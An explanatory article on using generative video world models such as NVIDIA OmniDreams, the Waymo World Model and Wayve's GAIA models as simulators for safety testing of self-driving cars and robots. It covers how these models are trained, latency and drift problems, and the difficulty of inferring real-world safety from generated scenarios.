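# Generative video world models as simulators for safety testing of vehicles and robots

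## Why developers test vehicles and robots in generated video

A generative video world model is a neural network that takes recent camera footage and the actions of a vehicle or robot, and generates video of what would happen next. Developers of self-driving cars and robots now use these models as simulators. They let the control software act in the generated video and check whether it does anything dangerous, without using a real car or robot.

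Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has run one such test. It starts with recorded data from a real event, then switches partway through to camera images and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) generated by the company's Waymo World Model. The Waymo Driver, the company's driving software, avoids a vehicle travelling in the wrong direction, without anyone being put at risk. It is harder to tell whether the same software would avoid a real wrong-way driver, and Waymo gave no figures on how closely such runs match real driving when it announced the model.

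### The parts of a generated test

The trained system under test is the *policy*. It turns sensor readings into actions, such as steering and braking or the movements of a robot arm. In driving, the vehicle that the policy controls is the *ego vehicle*, which distinguishes it from everyone else on the road. The *world model* takes past observations and an action and predicts what the sensors will record next. (Usage varies, and some engineers also call physics simulators and 3D reconstructions world models.)

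Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, a study of world models for testing robots, write the exchange between the two as a pair of formulas. At time $t$ the policy $\pi$ receives an observation $o_t$, the robot's own state $s_t$ and a task instruction $l$, and returns an action $a_t = \pi(o_t, s_t, l)$. The world model $M_\theta$ then produces the next stretch of video:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1:t+H} \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, a_{\le t}, l)$$

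The hat marks predicted observations, and $H$ is the number of steps predicted. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples one of many possible futures, so the same test can end differently on a second run. The policy receives the new images as if they came from its cameras and acts again, and the cycle repeats, roughly every half second in NVIDIA's driving simulator OmniDreams. One episode from starting scene to end, real or simulated, is called a *rollout*.

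This is a *closed-loop* test because the policy's actions change what it receives next. In an *open-loop* test, the policy proposes a path for each moment of a recorded drive, and a program compares that path with the one the human driver took. The next image is always the next recorded image, whatever the policy proposes. Open-loop scores are convenient, but they miss the feedback between the policy's actions and the scene, as *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out. Suppose a policy drifts ten centimetres toward the kerb at every step. The drift adds up in a closed-loop test, but the policy scores well in an open-loop test because each new frame puts it back in the middle of the lane.

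A model that only continues a clip cannot run such a test. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish this passive prediction from prediction that depends on given actions and from closed-loop interaction, where actions and predictions alternate. Closed-loop interaction is the most demanding of the three. *HelloWorld* (2026), which couples a driving world model to an NVIDIA policy, describes the difficulty. After a few steps, the policy is making decisions from generated images and the world model is continuing from its own earlier output, so neither is still working from the recorded drive.

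### What real tests cannot supply

Dangerous events are rare on real roads. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros et al., 2017), which introduced a widely used open-source driving simulator, lists some of them: a child running onto the road, an accident ahead, a driver on the wrong side. Waymo estimated in *Communications of the ACM* that a car might have to drive hundreds of thousands of miles to meet one particular situation, such as a pedestrian suddenly emerging from a parked car. A large fleet meets such situations sooner, and Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But each rare event on those miles happened once, in one form, and tested whatever version of the software was in the car that day. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) cites estimates that proving safety by mileage alone would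 take millions or billions of miles.

Developers can stage hazardous events on a closed track, as Waymo does. People there have jumped out of canvas bags and portable toilets at the roadside. Engineers record the staged scene, reproduce it in simulation, and change the positions or speeds of the other road users until the ego vehicle needs an urgent manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Waymo (2022) acknowledges that some scenes cannot be staged, either because high speeds make them too dangerous or because they depend on an intersection that the track does not have.

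A household robot can cause harm with ordinary objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a study by Google DeepMind's robotics team, gives examples of things a general-purpose robot should not do, such as putting plastic on a stove or leaving broken glass on the floor. Setting up real scenes that could lead a policy to make these mistakes can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people, and the study describes safety tests on hardware as "often simply infeasible".

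Robot trials are slow even when they are harmless. Someone has to put the objects back, start the robot, watch it and write down the result. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full evaluation of OpenVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions. This required over 100 hours of human labour, or about two and a half minutes per rollout. Most teams run far fewer rollouts, normally under 25 per condition, according to *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026). With 25 rollouts, a policy that truly succeeds half the time can easily score anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent by luck. Nobody can return a physical scene to exactly the same state either, so two policies never face quite the same test. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a report on a robot-learning competition,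 concludes that real rollouts are the evidence that ultimately matters, but are too costly and sparse to guide the many choices involved in building a policy.

Some of the human labour in testing real robots can be avoided. Zhou and colleagues trained one network to judge success and another to reset the scene, and their robots then ran about 500 rollouts in 24 hours with about three human interventions. This weakens the case for using generated video to save labour, but the case for using it to avoid danger largely remains, because a robot that runs unattended all night is poorly suited to trials with broken glass and hot stoves.

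### Four kinds of test environment

A driving simulator must move the other road users and supply the data that the ego vehicle's sensors would record. Simulators differ in how they do each task.

*Log replay* moves other road users along the paths a test car recorded. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) observes that nothing could be closer to real traffic if the ego vehicle also repeats its recorded drive. Replay is also reproducible. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replayed traffic for testing, so that errors in the traffic model do not affect the driving model's score.

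Replayed traffic becomes unrealistic when the ego vehicle departs from the recording, because the other vehicles cannot respond. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such traffic as "completely indifferent to your actions". A following car that would have braked in reality drives into the ego vehicle's rear. Replay can also hide a danger. A driver who slowed for the recorded car slows again, even if the policy has given no reason to, and a near miss disappears from the test. Zhang and colleagues assembled 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path and others have to respond. With replayed traffic, 83 per cent produced a collision. They chose the scenarios to force a reaction, so the figure does not describe everyday testing, but safety tests include many such situations.

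Waymo uses the term "open-loop" more loosely, to describe this kind of simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines replayed traffic with newly rendered camera images. The ego vehicle can steer freely and the images change to match, but the surrounding cars don't react to its movements, so only the traffic is open-loop.

*Game-engine simulators* such as CARLA build everything from scratch. Artists model the buildings, cars and pedestrians, a physics engine moves them, and simple rules make the traffic follow lanes, obey lights and avoid collisions. The tester controls every detail and can read off the exact position of every moving object, so it is always clear whether two of them touched. But the images often look unlike real camera data, as *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes, and the rules limit how the traffic and pedestrians can behave. In the original CARLA, a pedestrian hit by a car vanished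 after a moment and another appeared elsewhere.

Robot developers similarly use physics simulators, but these must also model how a robot touches things. Friction and contact are hard to compute, and cloth and liquids are harder. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the gap between simulated and real results to the approximations that make these simulators fast enough to use. According to the Google DeepMind study, matching the look of one real scene can take an expert months.

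*Reconstruction-based simulators* rebuild a recorded drive in 3D, now mostly by fitting a cloud of small translucent blobs to the recorded images, a method called 3D Gaussian splatting. A program can then render the scene from a slightly different position. The simulated street looks real because it is based on footage of a real one, and engineers can quickly turn a road incident into a test. But the cameras recorded only what was visible from the route. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes such simulators as good near the recorded route and poor beyond it, and Waymo reports visual breakdowns when the simulated route strays too far from the original. Both companies are promoting a generative alternative, though NVIDIA also sells reconstruction software. The recording may also show only one side of another car. *RECAST* (2026) fills in the rest by generating a complete vehicle from a single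 recorded image, so reconstruction and generation already overlap.

*Generative video* models produce sensor data from a starting image, a layout of the road and its users, or a written description, without needing a recording of the place. Examples include the Waymo World Model, NVIDIA's Cosmos family and GAIA-3 from the British company Wayve. These models can show events that no fleet has recorded often, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or furniture floating down a flooded street. They can also keep producing a plausible view after the ego vehicle leaves the recorded route. For robots, they can depict cloth and people without anyone writing equations for them.

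Generated video also has faults. OmniDreams needs sixteen of NVIDIA's data-centre processors to run four cameras at full speed, far more computing power than a reconstruction needs. Errors accumulate over a long rollout, and *RAD-2* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid generating images altogether. Objects sometimes appear, vanish or deform in ways that break the laws of physics. Unlike a game engine, a video model produces only images and does not compute whether, for example, a cup fell, so the Google DeepMind team had people watch and score each generated rollout.

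Other road users in generated video can still follow a fixed recording instead of responding to the vehicle being tested. OmniDreams draws cars and pedestrians where a separate map of moving boxes places them, and if those boxes come from a recording, the traffic is still log replay. NVIDIA presents generative models as a fourth tier of "perception realism", above abstract graphics, artists' models and reconstructions. These tiers rank simulators by appearance, and a lifelike picture can still show the wrong consequence of braking.

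### The inference from generated tests to real safety

Suppose a policy fails in 1 per cent of its generated tests. What does that tell anyone about the road? Zhao and colleagues define the number that a safety test is after. Let $D$ be all the scenarios that can arise in the conditions for which the vehicle is designed, let $Op(x)$ be the relative frequency of scenario $x$ in real operation, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the vehicle fails in $x$ and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure in a randomly selected scenario is

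$$\theta = \int_{x \in D} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

How often a scenario occurs matters as much as how often the policy fails in it. Suppose one scenario in a million involves a wrong-way driver and the policy fails in half of those, while one in a thousand involves a sudden lane change and the policy fails in 1 per cent of those. The lane changes then contribute twenty times as much to $\theta$. A generated test replaces $Op(x)$ with a designer's choice of scenarios and $I(x)$ with what happens in the video.

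*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for statistical or formal links between claims about simulation and claims about the real world. For generated video, that link depends on six premises.

1. The scenarios can happen, and testers know how often they do. A designer can generate a thousand wrong-way cars without any idea how often, or at what speeds, real drivers end up on the wrong side.
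2. The generated world responds to the policy's actions as the real one would. The video may show a car stopping cleanly on wet asphalt where real tyres would slide.
3. Other people and vehicles react as real ones do. A generated wrong-way driver may swerve back into lane in time, when a drunk or confused one would keep coming.
4. The policy treats generated images as it treats real ones. Faint traces of the generator, too slight for a person to notice, may change what the policy detects and therefore how it drives.
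5. The simulator's errors are independent of the policy. The simulator may flatter one policy and penalise another, for instance because one of them tends to drive into situations that the video model renders badly.
6. Agreement measured on ordinary cases holds for dangerous ones. A simulator that matches reality in lane-keeping and gentle braking may go wrong in the last half second before a crash, where developers have few real outcomes for comparison.

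Conclusion: the failure rate in generated tests tells us the real one.

Premises 2 to 4 will never hold exactly, but a simulator can still be useful. If a policy fails 8 per cent of generated tests and 5 per cent of real ones, a developer can correct for the difference. Premises 5 and 6 allow the developer to apply that correction to the next version of the policy, and to collisions that nobody will stage.

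## How a video model becomes a simulator

A text-to-video model can already generate a short, convincing clip of a street, but it produces the whole clip at once, accepts no driving commands, and is usually too slow to run in real time. Engineers have to fix all three problems before a policy can drive in the video. OmniDreams is the clearest example of these fixes, because NVIDIA released its code, the trained model and a detailed account of its training in June 2026. NVIDIA made OmniDreams by further training Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a general video model, on about 21,000 hours of driving.

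### Learning to remove noise

An OmniDreams frame has 704 by 1,280 pixels with three colour values each, so one second of video from one camera contains about 81 million numbers. An encoder network first compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called *latents*, and a decoder network turns the latents back into pixels. In OmniDreams, each latent frame represents four frames of video. This compression loses some fine detail, which can include distant traffic lights.

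The main network works only on latents. It learns by repairing video that the engineers have deliberately spoiled with noise, using a method called *flow matching*, which *NVIDIA OmniDreams* sets out in full. Take a latent video $x$ from the training data, random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and a number $t$ between 0 and 1. Mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean video, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. In between, it moves along a straight line with the constant velocity $\epsilon - x$. The network $u_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and any extra information $c$, such as a text prompt, and predicts that velocity. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error:

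$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert u_\theta(x_t, t; c) - (\epsilon - x)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

For example, suppose the clean value is 2 and the noise is −1. Halfway between them, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. Subtracting half the velocity from the mixture gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the clean value.

One step would recover the video only if the network's prediction were perfect. Many different videos could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average of their velocities. One large step from pure noise therefore produces a blurred average of many possible streets. To avoid this, the generator takes many small steps from the noise, making a new prediction at each. The early steps settle the broad layout, and the later ones fill in detail that fits it. Different starting noise leads to a different video.

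### Generating in order

An ordinary video model removes noise from all the frames of a clip together, so frame 10 can depend on frame 60. That cannot work in a closed loop, because at frame 10 the policy has not yet decided what it will do by frame 60. The network has to be *causal*, which means that each frame depends only on the past. In symbols, the probability of a latent video with $T$ frames becomes a product:

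$$p(x^{1:T}) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

OmniDreams is a transformer, a network in which each patch of video draws information from other patches through attention. It generates video in *chunks* of a few frames each. NVIDIA made the model causal by blocking attention to later chunks. Each chunk depends on earlier chunks, and the frames within a chunk can depend on one another.

The causal model also has to handle flaws in its own earlier output. NVIDIA trained it with a method called Diffusion Forcing, which gives every frame its own noise level. One frame may be nearly clean while the next is almost pure noise, so the network trains to continue from earlier frames of varying quality.

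Making the model causal initially made its video worse. NVIDIA ran BEVFormer, an existing vehicle detector, on the generated frames to check whether vehicles appeared where they should. The detector's precision score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 for the original model to 0.221 for the causal one. A later stage of training raised it to 0.400.

### Turning actions into pictures

OmniDreams receives a simple diagram of the road rather than a steering angle. The policy proposes a path, and AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator, calculates where the car will be. A conventional graphics program then draws the diagram, which NVIDIA calls the world-scenario map, from that position. It has yellow lane lines, purple crosswalks and blue boxes for cars, shaded to show which way each vehicle faces. A small network encodes the map and adds the result to the data the video model works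 from, so the model in effect fills in the appearance of a scene whose layout is already set.

The model also takes a written prompt, which sets the weather, lighting and time of day, and a single starting image, which shows what the street looks like.

Training the model to link diagrams to video required diagrams of real drives. NVIDIA took the lanes and signs from detailed city maps and used a detector to find and track vehicles and pedestrians ten times a second. It generated the captions with a language model that accepts images. The first stage of driving training used 16,600 hours of footage, and later stages used 4,944 hours with more accurate labels. The recordings came from 15 countries. NVIDIA removed clips with unreliable sensor data, reduced the number of repetitive ones, such as straight highway driving, and gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and pedestrians.

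This design leaves much of the simulation to ordinary software. AlpaSim tracks the position of the ego vehicle and of every box, so collisions are as easy to detect as in a game engine. But the design also gives the video model little influence over what happens. If the prompt specifies snow, the model draws snow, and the car will slide only if AlpaSim's physics software makes it slide.

### A memory of about one second

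Each new chunk has to match the earlier ones, or a parked car could suddenly change colour. When a transformer processes a patch of video, it computes a *key*, which helps determine how relevant that patch is to other patches, and a *value*, which holds the information the patch can contribute to them. OmniDreams stores the keys and values in a *key-value cache*, so it can refer to earlier frames without processing them again.

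If the cache kept every frame, it would keep growing and slow the model down. NVIDIA therefore keeps only the most recent 24 frames in the one-camera version and 32 in the four-camera version, which is about one second of video at 30 frames a second. The first frame also stays in the cache as a fixed reference for how the scene should look.

Suppose a passing bus hides a parked van for two seconds. By the time the van comes back into view, the cache no longer holds any frame that showed it. The map still contains the van's box, so a vehicle reappears in the right place, but it may have a different colour or shape. A change in the van's colour may have little effect on a driving policy, but it is more serious if a pedestrian disappears behind the bus as an adult and comes out looking like a child.

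### Making it fast

Taking many small steps for every chunk would be too slow, so NVIDIA trained OmniDreams to generate each one in two steps. It did this through *distillation*, in which a fast model learns to match the results of a slower one. NVIDIA used 58,000 high-quality clips of demanding scenes for this stage.

Self Forcing also addresses the errors that build up over a rollout. It trains the model to continue from its own output, as it must in a test, rather than from real footage, as in ordinary training. It then scores the whole resulting video.

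Two further networks provide the score. One represents real video and stays fixed, while the other keeps learning what OmniDreams currently produces. The difference between their predictions shows how to change a generated clip to make it more like real footage. The quantity that this procedure reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of videos $p_\theta$ is from the real one $p_{\text{data}}$:

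$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{data}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right]$$

The average covers only videos that the model generates, so the model is penalised heavily for producing events that never happen in reality but only slightly for omitting events that happen occasionally. This favours realism over variety, which is a drawback for safety testing because testers are looking for those occasional events. The world-scenario map reduces the problem by specifying where the vehicles go, but it does not specify how a pedestrian stumbles or how a load slips off a lorry.

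After distillation, the one-camera version generates 68 frames a second on a single GB300, one of NVIDIA's data-centre processors. NVIDIA concludes that making the model real-time "did not cost quality", and the distilled model does match or beat the slow original on nearly every measure. However, that comparison used the original decoder. OmniDreams reaches its top speed with a lighter decoder, which makes the video noticeably less realistic. Its distance from real video, on a measure explained below, rises from 24.8 to 45.4. The fast version still puts vehicles in the right places. The vehicle detector's score falls only from 0.400 to 0.376, about level with the slow original.

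If every patch in $N$ cameras could attend to every other patch over $T$ frames, the computation would grow with $N^2T^2$. NVIDIA instead limits attention to each camera's own past and to the other cameras' views at the same moment. Even so, a single processor generates only 12 frames a second with four cameras. A 20-second rollout needs about 48 seconds of video generation, which is acceptable for overnight batch tests because AlpaSim can wait for the next images. Real-time speed matters more when a person is driving in the generated world, which OmniDreams also allows.

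### What chunks cost

AlpaSim and OmniDreams exchange data once per chunk. AlpaSim sends the car's path and the prompt, and OmniDreams draws the map, generates the frames and returns them as JPEG images. The two versions differ in how much video each exchange covers.

| | One camera | Four cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per chunk | 8 | 16 |
| Duration of a chunk at 30 frames a second | 267 ms | 533 ms |
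| Distance a car covers in that time at 50 km/h | 3.7 m | 7.4 m |
| Time needed to generate a chunk | 118 ms on one processor | 151 ms on sixteen processors |

OmniDreams needs the positions of the ego vehicle and all other road users for every frame of a chunk before it can generate any of those frames, so their paths are fixed until the chunk ends. If the policy changed the ego vehicle's course partway through, the remaining frames would show the wrong view, and the simulator would have to discard them.

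NVIDIA considered two ways of handling this, and AlpaSim uses the one called *pre-fetch* generation. At the start of each chunk, the policy plans its path and the traffic simulator plans paths for everyone else. AlpaSim fixes these paths, requests the video, and then releases each frame to the policy when a real camera would have captured it.

Suppose a child steps into the road 50 milliseconds after a four-camera chunk begins. The policy receives images of the child almost at once, but the car keeps to its old path for another 483 milliseconds. At 50 km/h it travels 6.7 metres in that time. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 14 metres on a dry road, so the delay increases the stopping distance by about half.

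The alternative is *post-fetch* generation. AlpaSim would first run the policy and the traffic through the whole half-second chunk without new images, and only then request video of it. The policy could keep adjusting its path using the vehicle's position and speed, but it would have to plan with its latest image older than its latest known position. NVIDIA notes that the software in production cars can often do this, while research models often cannot. Post-fetch images also belong to an earlier time than the request for them. NVIDIA chose pre-fetch mainly because handling events out of order can cause bugs that are hard to find.

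With either method, nothing the cameras show during a chunk can affect the car's movement until the next one. This can make a policy look more dangerous than it is. Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving policy, normally plans ten times a second in tests. When NVIDIA compared policies in OmniDreams and in a reconstruction-based simulator, it slowed them to one plan every 533 milliseconds in both. This kept the comparison between simulators fair, but the failure rates are for a car that replans only about twice a second. The delay could also hide a fault, because a policy that wavers between two plans when it replans ten times a second has far fewer chances to do so at the slower rate.

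Shorter chunks would reduce the problem. Each latent frame in OmniDreams covers four video frames, so its chunks could not be shorter than 133 milliseconds unless it compressed video differently. NVIDIA hopes that future models will generate one frame at a time. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), an announcement from the video-generation company Runway, describes a family of models that already generates video frame by frame in real time, including one that responds to robot commands.

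### Drift over a long rollout

The longer a rollout runs, the less its images resemble real video. NVIDIA measured this with the *Fréchet video distance*, or FVD. A separate network summarises each clip as a list of numbers that describe its content and motion. The FVD then compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ of these numbers for a set of real clips ($r$) and a set of generated ones ($g$):

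$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better, and two identical sets score 0. NVIDIA divided 20-second rollouts into four parts and compared each part with the same collection of real video. The FVD was 95.5 for the first five seconds, then 151.0, then 202.5, and 268.4 for the last five. (These figures are not comparable with the 24.8 and 45.4 above, which come from a different set of clips.)

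An earlier version reached a worse FVD of 409.2 in the last five seconds. Its teacher, a slower model, had trained only on short clips, so nothing in the earlier version's training showed it how a long rollout should look. NVIDIA continued the distillation with a teacher that had trained on longer clips. This removed much of the drift, but the FVD was still nearly three times as high at the end as at the start. For rollouts beyond 20 seconds, NVIDIA reports "stable multi-minute rollouts without obvious visual collapse". That is not enough for a safety test, because subtler changes can also affect a policy.

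The FVD compares whole collections of clips, so it cannot show whether the colours have shifted, a lane line has bent or a cyclist has merged with a lamp post. Even so, the figures are a reason for test designers to put the dangerous event early. If a policy hits a wrong-way car in the eighteenth second, it is hard to tell whether the policy is at fault or the images had deteriorated too far.

### Other designs

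Developers differ in how much of the simulated world they leave to the video model and in how much they have published about it. NVIDIA has published the most, including a paper on Cosmos 3, a newer family of general models that it calls "omnimodal" because they handle several kinds of data. OmniDreams still builds on the older Cosmos-Predict 2.5.

Wayve's first model, GAIA-1, worked much like a language model. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it converted video, text and actions into a sequence of tokens and predicted how the sequence would continue. A diffusion network, which generates images by removing noise, then turned the predicted tokens into video. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed the next version, GAIA-2, to produce consistent video from several cameras. They trained it with flow matching on continuous latents,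 as NVIDIA later did with OmniDreams, rather than on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Users of GAIA-2 can specify how the ego vehicle moves, what other road users do and how the road is laid out.

Wayve described those two models in technical papers, but has released less about their successors. In December 2025, it announced GAIA-3, which has 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). According to Autonomous Vehicle International, its new uses include generating dangerous variants of a scene and showing the same scene through the cameras of a different vehicle. The magazine also reports Wayve's statement that early studies found a close match with real driving results.

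Wayve announced GAIA-4 in August 2026, again on its blog. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a model that predicts the road layout instead of receiving it as input, describes GAIA-4 as a closed-loop simulator built around recorded scenes. Selected road users can respond to the ego vehicle while the rest of the scene follows the recording. This compromise between log replay and a fully generated world keeps most of the scene tied to real events.

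The Waymo World Model began as Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates worlds a user can explore. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar readings as well as camera images, and to respond to driving actions, scene layouts and written instructions. Waymo says the model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the Waymo Driver's sensors would record. The company claims "the highest degree of realism and factuality" for these simulations because they start from actual footage. That argument is stronger for the camera images than for the lidar, because a dashcam does not measure distance and the model has to infer every lidar reading from the picture.

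Waymo announced its model in a blog post with example videos. Outsiders cannot measure drift or chunk length from these, as they can from NVIDIA's report. In October 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Genie 4, a newer version of the technology underlying Waymo's model. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, list sound, better physics and more natural human movement among its improvements. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it is a research preview open only to selected testers.

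Google DeepMind's robotics team used a simpler method with Veo, a text-to-video model. In the study of Gemini Robotics policies, the team trained Veo further on robot data so that it takes a starting image and a series of future robot poses and generates the matching video. The robot policy needs four camera views, so the team tiled them into one picture and had Veo generate them as a single video, whereas NVIDIA added new attention layers to keep its cameras consistent. With tiling, the four views have to share the resolution of one frame.

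Veo's task is also harder than that of OmniDreams. The poses specify where the robot's arms go, but no separate software tracks the objects around them. When a gripper closes on a cup, the video model alone determines whether the cup rises, slips or passes through the gripper.

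## Making rare and dangerous scenarios

The drives that Waymo generated to announce its World Model include encounters with a tornado and an elephant. Both look convincing. To estimate real safety from either one, a tester also has to know whether the events could unfold as shown and how often they happen on the roads where the car will drive.

Plausibility, possibility and known frequency are easy to confuse. A scenario is plausible if a person watching the video notices nothing wrong. It is possible if it obeys the laws of physics, including the limits of tyres and human legs. Its frequency is known only if someone has counted how often it, or something close to it, happens in real operation.

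A cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in front of the ego vehicle, can look plausible on video but be physically impossible. Suppose the other car has to move 3.5 metres sideways, accelerating for half the manoeuvre and slowing for the other half. It needs a sideways acceleration of $a = 4d/t^2$ to cover a distance $d$ in time $t$. Over two seconds that is 3.5 m/s², which any car can manage. Over one second it is 14 m/s², but ordinary tyres on dry asphalt lose grip at around 9 or 10 m/s². The one-second version still looks like an aggressive driver on video, so a policy can fail a test by not avoiding a manoeuvre that cannot happen.

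Strange-looking scenes can be common. Besides the tornado, Waymo generated a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a large fleet in American cities probably encounters one most Halloweens.

Meteorologists keep long records of tornadoes, but the relevant frequency is how often a driverless car meets one, and that depends on whether the operator suspends service when a warning comes. A real tornado would also push the car sideways and throw debris at it, while a video can show the funnel without either effect. A car would almost never meet an elephant in Phoenix, but elephants are a familiar hazard on some roads in India and Sri Lanka.

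### Changing a recorded drive

The most cautious way to make a scenario is to change only the ego vehicle's path. *Wayve* (2026), an independent summary of the company's research, describes a GAIA-3 feature called World-on-Rails that does this, leaving the other vehicles, pedestrians, lighting and weather unchanged. Waymo uses the same idea to assess whether its car could safely have gone ahead when it yielded.

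GAIA-3 can change the ego vehicle's path in a recorded drive, putting it on course for a side-on or head-on collision or letting it drift towards one. Everything around the vehicle comes from the recording, so most of the scene is possible, but the driving policy being tested may rarely take the new path. If a test begins with the car already across the centre line, the significance of a crash depends on how often the policy would get into that position. The other drivers also keep to their recorded paths, as in any log replay, so they don't react to what the ego vehicle does.

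Testers can create a dangerous scenario by editing the layout of a scene, moving other road users or adding new ones. Waymo's engineers can also change the traffic lights and redraw the road. The street and the ego vehicle's starting position can stay the same, but a path drawn by hand may be physically impossible. Where the layout consists of boxes with exact positions, as in OmniDreams, a short program can reject an impossible path, such as a lane change completed in one second, before the model generates any video.

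Another safeguard is to copy manoeuvres that people already perform on test tracks. According to *Wayve*, GAIA-3 generates virtual versions of tests from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. In one test, a car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, and in another, a car approaches a stationary one from behind. Both manoeuvres are possible, since test tracks run them with dummy vehicles, but Euro NCAP did not choose them to match how often each occurs in traffic.

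Russell and colleagues designed GAIA-2 to accept explicit settings and a less direct form of control, numerical summaries of a scene from a separate driving model. A developer can use such a summary to request scenes similar to a given one without listing its parts. The new scenes then keep whatever the summary captures, but nobody can list exactly what that is.

A written prompt is usually enough to change the weather. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using prompts to set the weather and time of day, and structured inputs to set the road users and traffic lights. OmniDreams works in much the same way, and its prompt changes the appearance of a scene but not its geometry. If a policy repeatedly fails in the snowy version of a scene and passes in the sunny one, the appearance of snow is therefore the likely cause.

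The same separation makes the frequency hard to estimate. People slow down in snow and leave larger gaps. A tester who adds snow to a drive recorded in July gets winter images with summer traffic, a combination that may be much rarer than either. The frequency of a cut-in during snow is

$$P(\text{snow}) \times P(\text{cut-in} \mid \text{snow})$$

and recordings from dry days supply only $P(\text{cut-in} \mid \text{dry})$.

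### Inserting an object that the map does not contain

A tester can add an elephant to an OmniDreams test by painting it into the starting image and letting the model continue from there, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that this often produces visual faults and inconsistent motion. The elephant has no box in the world-scenario map, which gives the model the positions of moving things. The model therefore generates every new chunk from conflicting inputs, because the earlier frames contain an elephant and the map shows that piece of road as empty.

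Adding a box might not solve the problem. The boxes in the training data marked vehicles, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, so the model was not trained on any box that marked an elephant and might well generate a lorry there instead.

NVIDIA instead trained another version of OmniDreams on maps from which it had randomly deleted the boxes of moving road users but not those of parked vehicles. The real video still showed the road users whose boxes were missing, so the model had to learn to continue their motion from the earlier frames, the starting image and the surroundings. In a test, an elephant painted into the first frame can stay in the video and walk without a box.

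The tester gives up some control in exchange, because the model determines where the elephant goes and may move it differently on the next run. AlpaSim also has no record of the elephant's position, so it cannot detect a collision with it, and a person or another program has to judge from the video. The model may also generate moving objects on stretches of road that are empty in the map, because it has learned that such objects can exist without boxes. NVIDIA illustrates the method with example frames but does not report how often inserted objects last for a whole rollout or move credibly.

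### Editing a robot's scene

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes a method that starts with one photograph, taken from above the table, that shows most of the robot's small workspace. An image-editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changes the photograph according to a written description, for example by adding a pink brush. The policy also needs a side view and a view from each wrist, so a specially trained version of Veo generates those three from the edited photograph. The team then changes the robot's instruction from putting a banana in a bowl to putting the brush in it.

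The robot and the rest of the table should stay as they were, but the brush is partly invented. The wrist cameras capture sides of it that the overhead picture does not show, and no picture shows how heavy or stiff it is.

Google DeepMind's team made four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a soft toy of three or four inches as a distraction
- a soft toy of ten to twelve inches as a distraction
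- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a blue teacup or a toy jeep

The team then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as it could. Rebuilding a generated scene is the most direct way to show that it is possible, and this works well for scenes with teacups and soft toys.

It works less well for the hazardous scenes, which the team selected differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, reviewed each proposed pair of image and instruction. It kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard, something was ambiguous, and judging the danger required both the image and the instruction. For example, "Pick up the bottle" qualifies when there are several bottles and one is unsafe to handle. An order to pour bleach over an electronic device does not qualify, because a separate safety filter could block it before the robot moved.

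These rules select scenes where it is unclear how the robot will behave, which makes sense for finding faults, and the scenes did expose unsafe behaviour. But nobody knows how often a household robot would face such a request, so the failure rate on these scenes does not measure how often the robot would fail in a home.

### Fine-tuning on rare clips and searching for failures

If a model generates construction zones badly, its developer can train it further on recordings of construction zones. NVIDIA finds such clips with SIL-Wheel, a tool that can search millions of recordings by caption, visual similarity or the car's path. This fine-tuning changes the model, and therefore potentially every scene it generates afterwards, whereas the methods above hold a particular scene fixed.

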